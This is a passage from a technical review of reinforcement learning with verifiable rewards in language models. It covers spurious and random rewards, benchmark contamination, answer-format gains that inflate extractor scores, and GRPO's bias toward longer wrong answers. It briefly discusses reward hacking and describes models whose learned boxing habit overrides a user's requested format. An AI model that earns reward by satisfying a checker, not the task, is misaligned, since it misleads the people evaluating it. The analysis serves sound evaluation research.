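Shao and colleagues suggest two reasons why wrong labels could help. The labels were wrong answers that the model had often given, and many were close to the truth, so they rewarded largely correct reasoning. They also rewarded the model for producing an answer that the checker could parse. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) points out that parsing errors can also distort the score, because a model may gain points by writing the same answers where the extractor can find them.

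The gains rarely carried over to other model families. Wrong and random rewards left the scores of OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI, roughly unchanged, and Meta's Llama models often got worse. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data cutoff, true labels worked clearly better than the other rewards even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose score changed by −0.4 to 4.5 points with those other rewards.

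To explain the difference between model families, Shao and colleagues looked at how the models solved problems. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its responses, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output itself. It got 60.9% of those responses right, compared with 28% of the rest. Under most of the rewards, the share of responses with code rose to about 90% within 15 steps. With random rewards, it rose more slowly but eventually reached 95.6%.

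The habit of writing Python contributed to the gains. When Shao and colleagues made the untrained model start with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose by 15 points. Rewarding boxed answers also raised the score, but that gain disappeared when they rewarded only responses without Python. Rewarding answers that matched wrong labels still raised the MATH-500 score under the same restriction, so code can't have been the only useful habit. Shao and colleagues suggest that the model may also have learned to repeat itself less.

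Qwen2.5-7B, a general model from the same company, was less accurate when it used code. It used code in 92% of its responses and got 39.9% of those right, against 61.5% of its responses without code. Training with true, majority or wrong labels made it write less code. Training evidently favored whichever method already worked better for the model.

The run with true labels gives the best evidence about order. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, code use first rose sharply, then fell as the model got better at solving problems in words. By step 150, it wrote code for 237 of the 500 test problems, compared with 466 under the format reward, and its overall accuracy was higher. The model used code widely at first and more selectively later, as the claim about easy behaviors predicts. The early habit also didn't prevent the later improvement. But code use isn't clearly either a surface behavior or a matter of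 judgment, because a script can count it by searching for the word "python", while deciding to use code is a choice of method. The runs with other rewards can't show when judgment would have appeared, because those rewards gave the model little or no reason to develop it.

### Competing explanations

Random rewards are the hardest case to explain, since the average advantage of every response is zero. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability. The limit is proportional to the token's current probability, so with a band of 20%, a token with probability 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but one with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. This could favor what the model already tends to write. When they removed clipping in three different ways, random rewards no longer gave reliable gains, though results varied a lot between runs.

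In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they estimate that the rest of the training signal was at least 17 times larger. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it. They argue that clipping makes a model's output less varied, which may or may not improve its answers.

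Their own explanation is that random rewards help models that are strong relative to the training problems. Without clipping, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs improved from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps of random rewards, but then training became unstable and its score dropped. The model also improved with clipping. Qwen2.5-Math-7B made little progress when they switched it to harder competition problems.

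The mathematics behind this explanation can explain why strong models have steadier scores, but not why the scores rise. If n of G rollouts are correct, accurate rewards give the correct ones a total upward push of n(G − n)/G. Random rewards remove all of that push on average, so they push correct responses neither up nor down. Stronger models lose less because the push from accurate rewards shrinks as a model goes from half right to mostly right.

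Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, blame contamination, meaning that test problems were in the model's pretraining data. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems. Llama3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. On a test released later, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed no problems this way. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on freshly generated arithmetic problems that it couldn't have seen. Correct rewards gave steady gains, random ones made training unstable, and inverted ones quickly damaged its performance.

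They also found that the official chat template considerably lowered the base model's MATH-500 score, so much of the apparent gain only brought the model back to what it could do without the template.

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for memorized answers inside the network. After training on spurious rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B became more certain of the answers to contaminated problems but worse at predicting the text of the problems. Yan and colleagues traced the recall of answers mainly to layers 18 to 20, and could raise or lower performance on contaminated problems by scaling particular neurons. The model still improved slightly on the clean test, and the gains came on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. The team attributed these gains to better formatting and to abilities the model already had.

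Contamination is the best-supported explanation for much of the MATH-500 gain, but it probably doesn't explain all of it. The clean experiment used long arithmetic, which is a different kind of task from competition mathematics, so it changed more than whether the model had seen the problems. The improved Llama model doesn't settle the matter either, because both the model it was built from and its teacher model show signs of contamination, as *Exploration vs Exploitation* acknowledges. The paper also cites work by Oertell and colleagues, who did not find consistent gains from random rewards and attribute the gains others reported partly to how researchers evaluated the models. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

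The dispute makes MATH-500 scores limited evidence about the order of learning. If a model is recalling answers, a rising score can't be used to tell when its reasoning improved. Counts of code or boxed answers don't have this problem, but they may still reflect one company's pretraining data, because 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model used a Qwen model.

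## Learning to put the answer where the checker looks

To measure how much boxing contributes to a score, researchers need more than a count of boxed answers. They have to separate three things that a single accuracy figure combines. A response complies with the format if its answer is where the extractor reads it. It is correct if the answer it settles on is right, wherever that answer appears. It follows the current request if it uses the format that the prompt asks for.

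Most training runs use one answer format throughout. A model that has learned to follow format instructions therefore behaves the same as one that has learned to always use that format, until a prompt asks for a different one. Suppose a model trained to box its answers gets the island problem with an instruction to write the answer after four hash marks. If it boxes 448/15625 anyway, the answer is correct, but a program that searches for hash marks won't find it.

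### Splitting a gain into format and answers

Chang and colleagues measured format gain by scoring the same saved responses with two extractors. The strict extractor reads only a number that follows four hash marks, as the prompt requested. The lenient one reads that number if there is one and otherwise takes the last number in the response. If S is the strict accuracy and L the lenient accuracy, then L − S is the credit a model loses by writing answers in the wrong place. The change in strict accuracy is

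ΔS = F + ΔL, with F = (L − S before training) − (L − S after training)

F is the format gain, and ΔL is the gain that remains under the lenient extractor.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the small instruction-tuned model Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 11.1% with the strict extractor and 70.7% with the lenient one before training. After 100 steps of GRPO, it scored 75.4% with both. Training closed the 59.7-point gap between the two extractors and raised lenient accuracy by 4.6 points, so format accounts for 93% of the strict gain.

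| Model | Strict accuracy before (%) | Strict accuracy after (%) | Format gain (points) | Lenient gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11.1 | 75.4 | 59.7 | 4.6 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 10.2 | 41.5 | 26.2 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.7 | 91.6 | 14.1 | −0.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 65.6 | 85.4 | 15.8 | 4.1 |

Qwen2.5-7B's entire gain came from better answer formatting. OLMo-2 still improved by about four points under the lenient extractor, and two more training runs gave similar results, so formatting doesn't explain all of the improvement.

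A lenient extractor can also make mistakes, such as crediting a number that the model didn't mean as its answer. Chang and colleagues therefore had two non-authors judge 625 responses from three of the experiments. From these judgments, the real improvement for Qwen2.5-1.5B was estimated at 2.1 to 4.8 points, close to the lenient figure, but the sample was small and the 95% interval runs from −27 to +30 points. The judgments show that the strict score exaggerated the improvement by at least 34 points, but not whether the answers improved at all.

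The size of a format gain also depends on the prompt. When Chang and colleagues reworded the request, the untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 54.4% with the strict extractor instead of 11.1%, and adding one worked example had about the same effect. Training then added only 20.1 points with the reworded request and 16.8 with the worked example. A better prompt could therefore have produced much of this model's gain from reinforcement learning.

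The model learned the format mainly because the reward required it. When Chang and colleagues rewarded correct answers without requiring the hash marks, the average strict gain over three runs fell from 62.7 points to 7.3, although the runs varied widely. When they requested and rewarded boxes instead, Qwen2.5-1.5B gained 6.9 points, compared with 69.1 for hash marks on the same measure, because it started at 69% with boxes and 7% with hash marks. Both versions finished at about 76%. SmolLM2 initially used neither format well, and it gained about 30 points with either. These results agree with the toy model, in which format improves quickly only while there is still much of it to learn.

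### Released models and tests outside mathematics

Chang and colleagues trained their own models and measured these gains in the training subject. Researchers also test models trained on mathematics in other subjects, and often take higher scores there as a sign that the training improved reasoning more generally. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Zongye Lyu examined how much of this kind of gain comes from format, using three multiple-choice tests: MMLU and MMLU-Pro, which cover many academic subjects, and ARC-Challenge, which consists of school science questions. The main result comes from four pairs of released models. Each pair consists of a 7B base model (about seven billion parameters) and a version of it trained further by reinforcement learning.

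The method again uses two extractors on the same outputs. One comes from public evaluation code. Lyu wrote the other to recognize a clearly stated answer whether it is in a box or in the text. If the public extractor reports a gain g_rep and Lyu's finds a gain g_fix, then

format gain = g_rep − g_fix

format share = (g_rep − g_fix) / g_rep

On an ARC question about a runner's average speed, the base model ended its response with a sentence naming option B, and the trained model put B in a box. Both were right, but an extractor that reads only boxes marked only the trained model correct. Over 500 ARC questions, the trained model's gain over the base model was 30.6 points with that extractor and 9.8 points with Lyu's extractor, so format accounted for 68% of the 30.6-point gain.

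Lyu repeated this for each combination of model pair, test, prompt and public extractor, then pooled the 46 comparisons that showed a clear gain and that his own extractor could read well enough. The average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 with Lyu's, so 82% of the reported gain was format gain. Training had changed where the models put their answers. Among outputs with a readable answer, 58% from the trained models contained a box, compared with 27% from the base models.

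To check his extractor, Lyu had language models read a sample of the responses without seeing the correct answers or which model wrote them. The format share was 77% when scored by their readings. They found answers in about a tenth of the responses where his extractor had found none, and those answers were more often correct when they came from the trained models. So Lyu's extractor may slightly underestimate the improvement in answers, but the readings support the main finding.

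The 82% figure still depends heavily on which extractors and prompts Lyu chose. On the ARC outputs where the box-only extractor measured a gain of 30.6 points, a public extractor that also looks for letters in the text measured a gain of 1.0. Another, which looks for a line beginning "Answer:", measured a loss of 1.8. In a pilot with a different prompt, the share for one pair on MMLU was only 31%. Lyu also generated all the outputs himself, so the figure doesn't apply to the scores the models' developers published.

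The effect almost disappeared in a larger pair, Qwen2.5-32B and a version trained with a different recipe called DAPO, where the format share was 2.1% (95% interval −18.5% to 19.9%). The 32B base model already boxed nearly every answer when the prompt asked it to, and the trained model rarely used a box when the prompt didn't ask for one. Lyu had decided in advance that a share below 40% would limit his finding to models of 7B and below. But one pair can't show whether the difference is due to size, the training recipe or the base model.

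Format gain also largely vanished on free-form mathematics. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, 96% to 97% of the readable outputs contained a box both before and after training, so extractors that read only the box showed almost no format gain. Chang and colleagues found a large format gain on GSM8K because they required hash marks. The same test can therefore show a large format gain or none, depending on whether the model already uses the required format.

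### A habit that can override the request

If training taught models to follow formatting instructions, the models should switch formats when the prompt changes. Chang and colleagues tested this with five pairs of Qwen2.5-7B models. In each pair, they trained one model to write its answers after hash marks and the other to box them. Both started from the same model and trained on the same problems for the same number of steps. The researchers then tested every model on both formats.

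When asked to put its answer after hash marks, the untrained model did so in 95% of its responses. After training on boxed answers, this share fell in four of the five runs, by 35, 70, 36 and 74 percentage points, and rose by 2.5 points in the fifth. Nearly all the responses without the requested hash marks had a box instead, including 1,038 of 1,041 in the worst run. Two rewordings of the request produced drops in the same four runs.

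These models could still do the arithmetic. Training on the requested format gave an average advantage of 42.7 points under strict scoring, but −0.2 points when Chang and colleagues used a checker that searches the whole response for an answer. In most runs, training on boxes had made the model worse at following the requested format but had little effect on its answers.

The conflict didn't occur in the other direction. Models trained on hash marks still used boxes at least 99.5% of the time when asked. It also didn't occur when Chang and colleagues trained OLMo-2 on JSON or XML, which the model already used reliably. So a learned format doesn't always override the request, and the fifth Qwen run shows that the outcome can depend on chance differences in training.

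Models can also learn a format too narrowly. Chang and colleagues took a model trained to give GSM8K answers after hash marks and tested it on MATH-500, where 180 of the 500 answers are fractions, negative numbers, formulas or other expressions. On those 180 problems, the model wrote only digits after the hash marks 159 times, compared with 3 times before training. The number of correct answers after the marks fell from 87 to 13. In one response, the model worked out the right answer, −50, and boxed it, but then wrote 50 after the hash marks. In another, it turned 6 + 9i into 69. The model had apparently learned both to write the marks and to follow them with a whole number, which suits GSM8K.

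### How early models learn the format

None of these before-and-after comparisons shows the order in which a model learned its behaviors. A model that learned the format in its first ten training steps would produce the same row in the table above as one that learned it in its last ten. To find the order, researchers need to measure the model several times during training or do a run that rewards format alone.

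In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately with a reward for correct answers and a reward for format. The format reward was 1 if the response contained a box with valid mathematics inside, whether or not the answer was right. They tracked each model's average accuracy on MATH-500 and two competitions.

For about the first 15 steps, the two accuracy curves were almost the same. More than 85% of the total improvement came in those steps, which used fewer than 2,000 problems. After that, the model trained with the correctness reward became more accurate than the format-only model, which barely improved over the rest of the 100 steps. This is good evidence that, for this model, rewarding correct answers added little to rewarding format at first and more later.

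The correctness model finished only slightly ahead of the format-only model, averaging 53.0% compared with 51.6%. The untrained model averaged 36.6%. On MATH-500, the correctness model solved ten more of the 500 problems than the format-only model. The difference was much larger for some other model families.

| Base model | Untrained | Correctness reward | Format reward | Format and length reward |
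|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 43.1 | 41.0 | 43.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.6 | 62.7 |
| Llama 3.1-8B with extra mathematics training | 18.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 | 35.7 |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6 | 32.9 | 27.7 | 31.8 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 0.3 | 13.1 | 13.2 | 13.7 |

(Average accuracy on the three tests, in percent.)

The format reward produced 91% of the correctness model's gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but 59% for the Llama model and 44% for Mathstral, Mistral's mathematics model. Correct labels mattered more for these last two, so the early overlap of the two curves may be partly specific to Qwen models.

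The gain from a format reward isn't the same as format gain. A model rewarded only for boxes can also change how it solves problems, as Shao and colleagues saw when their format reward increased the use of Python. Another of Xin and colleagues' measurements helps to separate the two effects. If only answers in a valid format can score, accuracy is the product of the share of responses with a valid format, q, and the share of those that are correct, u:

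accuracy = q × u

On MATH-500, with randomly sampled responses, the untrained model used a valid format 87.3% of the time and was right 61.7% of the time, so u was about 71%. The format reward raised q to 96.3% but u only to 73%. The correctness reward raised q to 95.0% and u to 78%. By this estimate, the format reward mostly taught format, while the correctness reward also taught the model to give better answers.

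What Xin and colleagues call format learning includes both moving the answer into a box and repeating less. At the start of training, the models often repeated themselves, mainly by writing one box after another, but this largely stopped within 15 steps. The starting score was 61.7% when the researchers used random sampling and 50.8% when the model always chose its most probable next token, so the early gain looks larger with the second method.

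Xin and colleagues also tried adding a reward for length. If x is the length of a response divided by the maximum allowed, and p is the preferred value of x, the length reward is

R = 1 − (1 − x/p)² if x ≤ p

R = 1 − 2((x − p)/(1 − p))² if x > p

With p set to 0.5, R is 0 for an empty response, rises to 1 at half the maximum length, and falls to −1 at the maximum. Responses in the wrong format could earn at most zero in total. Training with this reward, which never uses the correct answer, brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 56.8%, higher than training with the correctness reward did. On the Llama model and Mathstral, it came within three points of the correctness reward's results.

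Memorized test problems could inflate the Qwen results, so Xin and colleagues also used three tests they considered unlikely to be contaminated. Average accuracy on these tests rose from 5.2% to 14.6% with the format reward, 16.3% with the correctness reward and 18.8% with the format and length reward, so memorized answers can't explain the whole effect. But one of the tests, AIME 2025, has only 30 problems, so the averages can't reliably rank the three rewards.

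Other runs also suggest that models learn the format first, even without a format-only reward. Liu, Nathani and colleagues (2026), in *WildSci*, trained Qwen models on multiple-choice science questions with a reward for correct answers alone. Their extractor could read 89% of the responses at step 5 and about 95% by step 20, but accuracy kept rising after that. *Learning on the Job* (2025) likewise reports that models that can't consistently produce well-formed responses tend to learn the expected format quickly. To avoid mistaking this for better reasoning, it proposes a lower bound on the improvement in correctness that accounts for answers the extractor couldn't read.

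In the small Qwen model that Du and colleagues tracked, the features for formatting also changed first. The largest changes were in the late layers, near the output. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, found something similar in 13 checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B trained on GSM8K. A simple classifier could tell early checkpoints from late ones using the model's internal activity at the final answer token, with a score of 0.93 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but it did little better than chance on the reasoning steps. This locates the change at the final answer but doesn't show that only the format changed. The model's accuracy also rose by just 3.3 points, so there may have been little change in reasoning to detect.

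### Format and the four conditions

A model learns the answer format early in training if it doesn't already use it. In one run that Chang and colleagues continued to 300 steps, Qwen2.5-1.5B had learned the hash format by step 100, when its lenient score had risen only 1.7 points. By step 300, that gain had reached 5.2 points. A model that already uses the required format shows no early format stage. When Chang and colleagues trained the same model on harder mathematics problems with boxed answers, its strict and lenient scores differed by only 0.2 points at the start, and training raised the strict score by at most 2.2 points. Most of the evidence also consists of accuracy scores, which are only a rough substitute for judgment.

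Learning the correct format can raise a model's score by itself, because the model gets credit for answers it could already produce. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, gained almost 14 points on GSM8K under strict scoring while its lenient score stayed the same.

Boxing the answer also doesn't lower the reward, since a box takes only a few tokens. But a second box adds nothing once the extractor can read the first, whereas an agent can often gain a little more reward by reacting even faster. Learning a format causes problems that the training reward doesn't capture, when a user wants a different format or an answer doesn't fit the learned pattern.

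Following the requested format is a legitimate part of the training task. The prompt asks for it, a program needs it to find the answer, and a model that complies is more useful than one that doesn't. Chang and colleagues note that correct formatting need not be reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. But the four conditions don't require an exploit, since fast reactions are also a legitimate part of playing a game well. The formatting habit does work against the task when a model boxes an answer after the user has asked for hash marks.

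Format gains hide a lack of improvement in judgment when people read a strict score as a measure of reasoning. The clearest case is MATH-500 with answers requested after hash marks. Averaged over three runs, training on GSM8K raised strict accuracy by 8.5 points, while human judgments suggest that the answers became 6.6 to 9.7 points less accurate. The uncertainty is too large to confirm a decline, but the judgments show that the strict score made the change look better than it was. A second answer extractor can reveal this without retraining.

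There is little sign that learning a format delays improvement in the answers themselves. Chang and colleagues' comparison of hash marks and boxes is a rough test, because Qwen2.5-1.5B had to learn the hash-mark format but mostly knew the boxed one. If learning the format delayed better answers, the model trained on hash marks should have lagged behind. It scored 76.1% at step 100, compared with 75.8% for the model trained on boxes, and 78.4% against 77.1% at step 300. However, the measurements were 100 steps apart, so the test would miss a short delay, and grade-school problems require little judgment about which approach to use.

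## Why responses grow longer during training

Once a model boxes every answer, it can't improve further at boxing, but its responses can keep getting longer for a whole training run. The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose responses lengthened steadily throughout training until it was using hundreds to thousands of tokens per problem. In a passage quoted in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), DeepSeek's researchers called this an increase in "thinking time" and attributed it solely to "intrinsic adaptation". In their view, the model used the extra tokens to explore and refine its solutions, and so learned to solve harder problems.

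Liu and colleagues instead attribute part of the growth to how GRPO's formula divides by response length, which would mean that a model can come to write more without reasoning any better. A rising length curve fits both explanations, so the useful evidence comes from experiments that change the formula, the problems or the token limit and measure length again.

### How GRPO favors long wrong answers

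GRPO divides by a response's length |o_i|, so each token gets a weight of A_i/|o_i|. If half the responses in a group are correct, the advantages are +1 and −1, and each token has a weight of ±0.01 in a 100-token response and ±0.001 in a 1,000-token response.

| Response | Weight per token in GRPO | Weight per token without the division |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | +1/100 | +1 |
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | +1/1,000 | +1 |
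| Wrong, 100 tokens | −1/100 | −1 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −1/1,000 | −1 |

When a 100-token answer and a 1,000-token answer are both wrong and earn a reward of 0, GRPO pushes each token of the short one down ten times as hard. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. The standard method for increasing expected reward multiplies the gradient of that sum by the advantage, A_i, whereas GRPO multiplies it by A_i/|o_i|, where |o_i| is the number of tokens in the response. In effect, GRPO treats the 1,000-token answer as a tenth as bad as the 100-token one. Short wrong answers lose the most probability, so the wrong answers that remain tend to be long.

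GRPO divides each response's loss by its length, which favors short answers among the correct ones. Each token in a correct 100-token answer gets ten times the weight of a token in a correct 1,000-token answer. If this division were the only influence on length, correct answers would get shorter while wrong ones got longer.

The reward does not depend on an answer's length. The length bias arises when the algorithm converts rewards into changes to the model, so wrong answers can get longer without receiving a higher reward.

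Other algorithms can have the same bias. Liu and colleagues found division by response length in five open-source implementations of PPO, including the code for *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, although PPO's published formula doesn't contain it. They suspect that it comes from pretraining code, which packs text into blocks of a fixed length, so dividing by that length weights all tokens equally. Longer responses in a PPO run are therefore not evidence against the bias as a cause of the growth.

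### What happens without the division

Liu and colleagues call their corrected version Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". Its objective is

J = (1/G) Σ_i (1/C) Σ_t min( ρ_it Ã_i , clip(ρ_it, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Ã_i )

with Ã_i = r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)

where C is a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed, in place of the response's own length. The new advantage Ã_i also leaves out the division by the group's standard deviation. That division gives extra weight to problems that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. With one correct response in 16, it multiplies the advantages by about 4.1, compared with 2 when half the responses are correct.

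In one experiment, researchers trained the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Under both objectives, responses got longer as the reward rose. With GRPO they kept getting longer even when the reward was improving more slowly, but with Dr. GRPO they did not. On five mathematics tests, the model trained with Dr. GRPO was about as accurate as the one trained with GRPO, and its wrong answers were much shorter.

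"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training" reports a similar pattern in a small Llama model with extra mathematics pretraining. Under GRPO, the model's accuracy and response length rose together, but Dr. GRPO kept the accuracy gain with much less growth in length. Without that comparison, the GRPO result could easily look like the model learning to reason at length.

GRPO's division by response length seems to explain some of the growth, particularly later in training and in wrong answers. It can't explain all of it, because responses also lengthened under Dr. GRPO, which removes that division. Dr. GRPO also removes the division by the standard deviation of rewards, which could affect length by changing how much hard problems count, so comparing the two methods doesn't fully isolate the effect of dividing by length.

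In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) looked at which responses cause the growth. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B in three ways on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The first method was GRPO, the second only made correct responses more likely, and the third also made wrong responses less likely. When the model learned only from correct responses, length stayed roughly constant. With the other two, correct responses became slightly longer, while wrong responses first got shorter and then much longer.

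Training on wrong answers therefore seems to drive most of the growth, as the bias would predict. Samineni and colleagues attribute the growth to combining equal credit for every token with division by length. But they didn't repeat the training without the division, and penalizing wrong answers could lengthen responses in other ways. For example, a model that learns to avoid a wrong conclusion may keep writing.

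Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) removed the bias in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*. They took a 1.5B model that had already learned to reason at length from DeepSeek-R1's outputs and trained it further, using either only its own correct responses or only its own wrong ones. They limited the trained models to 8,192 tokens per response and measured how much accuracy fell on AIME 2024, which roughly indicates how much a model depends on long responses.

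| Trained on | Objective | Accuracy on AIME 2024 (%) | Points lost with an 8,192-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong responses only | GRPO | 35.0 | 5.3 |
| Wrong responses only | Bias removed | 33.2 | 4.9 |
| Correct responses only | GRPO | 34.0 | 3.8 |
| Correct responses only | Bias removed | 33.7 | 3.7 |

The model trained on wrong responses depended more on long responses. After the correction, most of that difference remained and accuracy changed little. In this model, at least, the division explains only a small part of the difference, although a test of 30 problems can't measure such small gaps precisely.

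### Why the success rate matters

The division favors short correct answers and long wrong ones, so its overall effect should depend on how many of each there are. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* that high accuracy leads to shorter responses and low accuracy to longer ones. For example, with fixed weights of +1 for each correct response and −1 for each wrong one, a group with 12 correct responses out of 16 would mostly favor short answers, and a group with 4 correct would mostly favor long ones.

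GRPO largely cancels this effect by subtracting the group's average reward. With 4 correct responses out of 16, each correct one has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so the positive and negative advantages both total 6.9 in magnitude. With 12 correct, the advantages are +0.58 and −1.73, and the totals are again equal. If correct and wrong responses have similar lengths, their opposing effects roughly balance at any success rate. Liu, Yin and colleagues therefore judge the length bias to be "not very significant" in GRPO.

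The balance applies to the average over all responses, so wrong answers can still get longer. *R²PO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared an early GRPO checkpoint with a late one on 100 grade-school problems. Correct answers averaged 212 tokens at both checkpoints, while wrong ones went from 281 to 295. This increase is small and probably based on only a few dozen wrong answers, since the models solved most of the problems.

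The bias is stronger in Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a variant of GRPO that is more stable for models made of many specialized subnetworks. GRPO computes a separate probability ratio for each token, but GSPO computes one for the whole response:

s_i = ( π_new(o_i) / π_old(o_i) )^(1/|o_i|)

Here π_old(o_i) is the probability of the response when the model wrote it, and π_new(o_i) is its probability now. If s_i moves too far from 1, GSPO clips the entire response, and none of its tokens contribute to the update. Correct responses become more likely during training, so they reach the upper limit, while wrong ones become less likely and reach the lower limit. Liu, Yin and colleagues set the upper limit 0.0025 above 1 and the lower limit 0.002 below it. This kind of asymmetry is common, and it causes more wrong responses than correct ones to be clipped. The remaining update comes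 mainly from correct responses, and dividing by length favors the short ones among them.

In a test on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that processes images as well as text, GRPO made responses longer and GSPO made them much shorter. Everything except the objective was held constant.

Their correction, called LUSPO, multiplies each response's term by the response's length, which cancels the division. Two text models' responses also lengthened under GSPO, but they lengthened faster under LUSPO.

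| Model | Average length, GSPO | Average length, LUSPO | AIME 2024, GSPO (%) | AIME 2024, LUSPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2,611 | 3,940 | 11.8 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,757 | 11,014 | 76.7 | 83.6 |

LUSPO and Dr. GRPO both remove the division by response length, but LUSPO lengthened responses while Dr. GRPO mainly shortened wrong ones. The effect of this division on average length therefore depends on whether correct or wrong responses dominate the update. LUSPO's higher accuracy doesn't show that longer responses helped, because LUSPO also gives long responses more influence over everything else the model learns.

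### Harder problems and token limits

Even without any bias in the formula, an outcome reward favors longer responses when they are more often correct. A simplified model shows how. Suppose training can change only the model's tendency to keep writing instead of stopping after each token. With Dr. GRPO's objective and no clipping, one group of responses changes that tendency by an amount proportional to

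p(1 − p)(L₊ − L₋)

where p is the share of correct responses, L₊ is their average length, and L₋ is the average length of the wrong ones. Responses get longer if the correct attempts at a problem are longer than the wrong ones, and shorter if the wrong attempts are longer. The effect is largest at p = 0.5 and disappears when the model always succeeds or always fails.

The formula compares attempts at the same problem. Averages over a whole test can be misleading, because hard problems lead to both longer responses and more mistakes. Wrong answers may therefore be longer on average even if the longer attempts at any given problem succeed more often.

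Training data can reverse the trend. Liu, Yin and colleagues found that the vision model's responses became much shorter when they trained it with GSPO on visual science problems, but grew longer when they added about 17,000 competition mathematics problems. They attribute the growth to the more complex reasoning that mathematics requires. But the harder problems probably also lowered the success rate, which by their own argument makes the bias favor longer responses, and the experiment can't separate the two causes.

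The token limit also affects response length. A response that reaches the limit before giving an answer receives no reward, so training discourages such responses. This effect can be large, as in the 7B model that Mu and colleagues trained with a limit of 8,192 tokens.

| Token limit in the test | AIME 2024 before training (%) | AIME 2024 after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 55.3 | 54.4 |
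| 8,192 | 39.3 | 51.7 |

Training raised the model's score by 12 points under the short length limit, mostly because the model learned to finish its responses within that limit. Training did not improve the score when the limit was generous.

Some teams raise the limit on response length in stages. Mu and colleagues describe a schedule of 8,192, then 16,384, then 24,576 tokens, which another team adopted after seeing that most overlong responses were wrong or endlessly repetitive. A short limit early on saves computing time. But responses may lengthen later partly because the researchers raised the limit, so a length curve from such a run is hard to interpret without knowing when the limit changed.

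Failure can also make responses longer. In one run in *Residual Advantage* (2026), the average length of a 4B model's correct responses grew but stayed below about 4,000 tokens. The average for wrong responses rose much more sharply, then mostly fluctuated between 9,000 and 12,000, close to the limit. The reward penalized length only in correct responses, so it didn't discourage long wrong ones. The model may have kept writing because it hadn't found an answer. This was a single run with extra guidance from a teacher model, so ordinary outcome training may not produce such a wide gap.

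### Training that shortens responses

Outcome training often lengthens responses in mathematics, but it doesn't do so in every setting. In *CodeReasoner*, Tang, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained models to reason about short Python programs, for example by predicting a program's output. They first had a 7B coding model imitate a larger model's worked solutions, which made it prone to long and repetitive reasoning. At the start of GRPO, about 35% of its responses exceeded the token limit. By the end, 5% did, the average response was shorter, and the mean reward had risen from 0.6 to 1.8.

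The model's average accuracy over eight tasks was 61.0% after the imitation stage and 77.1% after reinforcement learning. The model had apparently been writing a lot that didn't help, but reasoning still mattered, because a version that had to answer without any averaged only 48.9%.

Tang, Ye and colleagues suggest two reasons for the decline: the starting model was verbose, and tracing a program may not benefit from longer reasoning the way mathematics does. The fall in overlong responses supports the first reason. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* provides some support for the second. It reports that median response lengths fell for two other models, Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B, during training on code, both with accurate rewards and when the researchers deliberately corrupted some of the rewards.

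Responses to mathematics problems can also stay about the same length. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), responses to MATH-500 problems averaged 466 tokens before reinforcement learning and between 433 and 557 afterward, depending on the training run. On open-ended requests, the models trained with an answer checker wrote about 440 tokens, compared with 668 for the base model.

In the most extreme case, a 7B model's responses shrank to almost nothing with ordinary GRPO. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, trained the model on about 40,000 questions about sound recordings. The reward depended on a correct answer and the required reasoning and answer tags, and the model could satisfy the format with hardly any text between the reasoning tags.

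Yu and colleagues note that some audio questions need only accurate listening, and that extra reasoning on these questions increases the risk of made-up details. If short responses are correct at least as often as long ones, an outcome reward doesn't favor longer responses, and GRPO's division by response length favors the shortest correct ones. This would explain the collapse, though the researchers didn't test the division separately. They prevented the collapse by also rewarding the quality of the reasoning, and they penalized reasoning that was too long.

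### Whether length itself earns reward

Under a pure outcome reward, a longer response with the same answer gets the same reward. Faster reactions, by contrast, can help a game agent win a fight even when its plan is no better than before. Length might still increase reward indirectly by giving a model room to finish a calculation it would otherwise have cut short, even if the model gets no better at choosing an approach.

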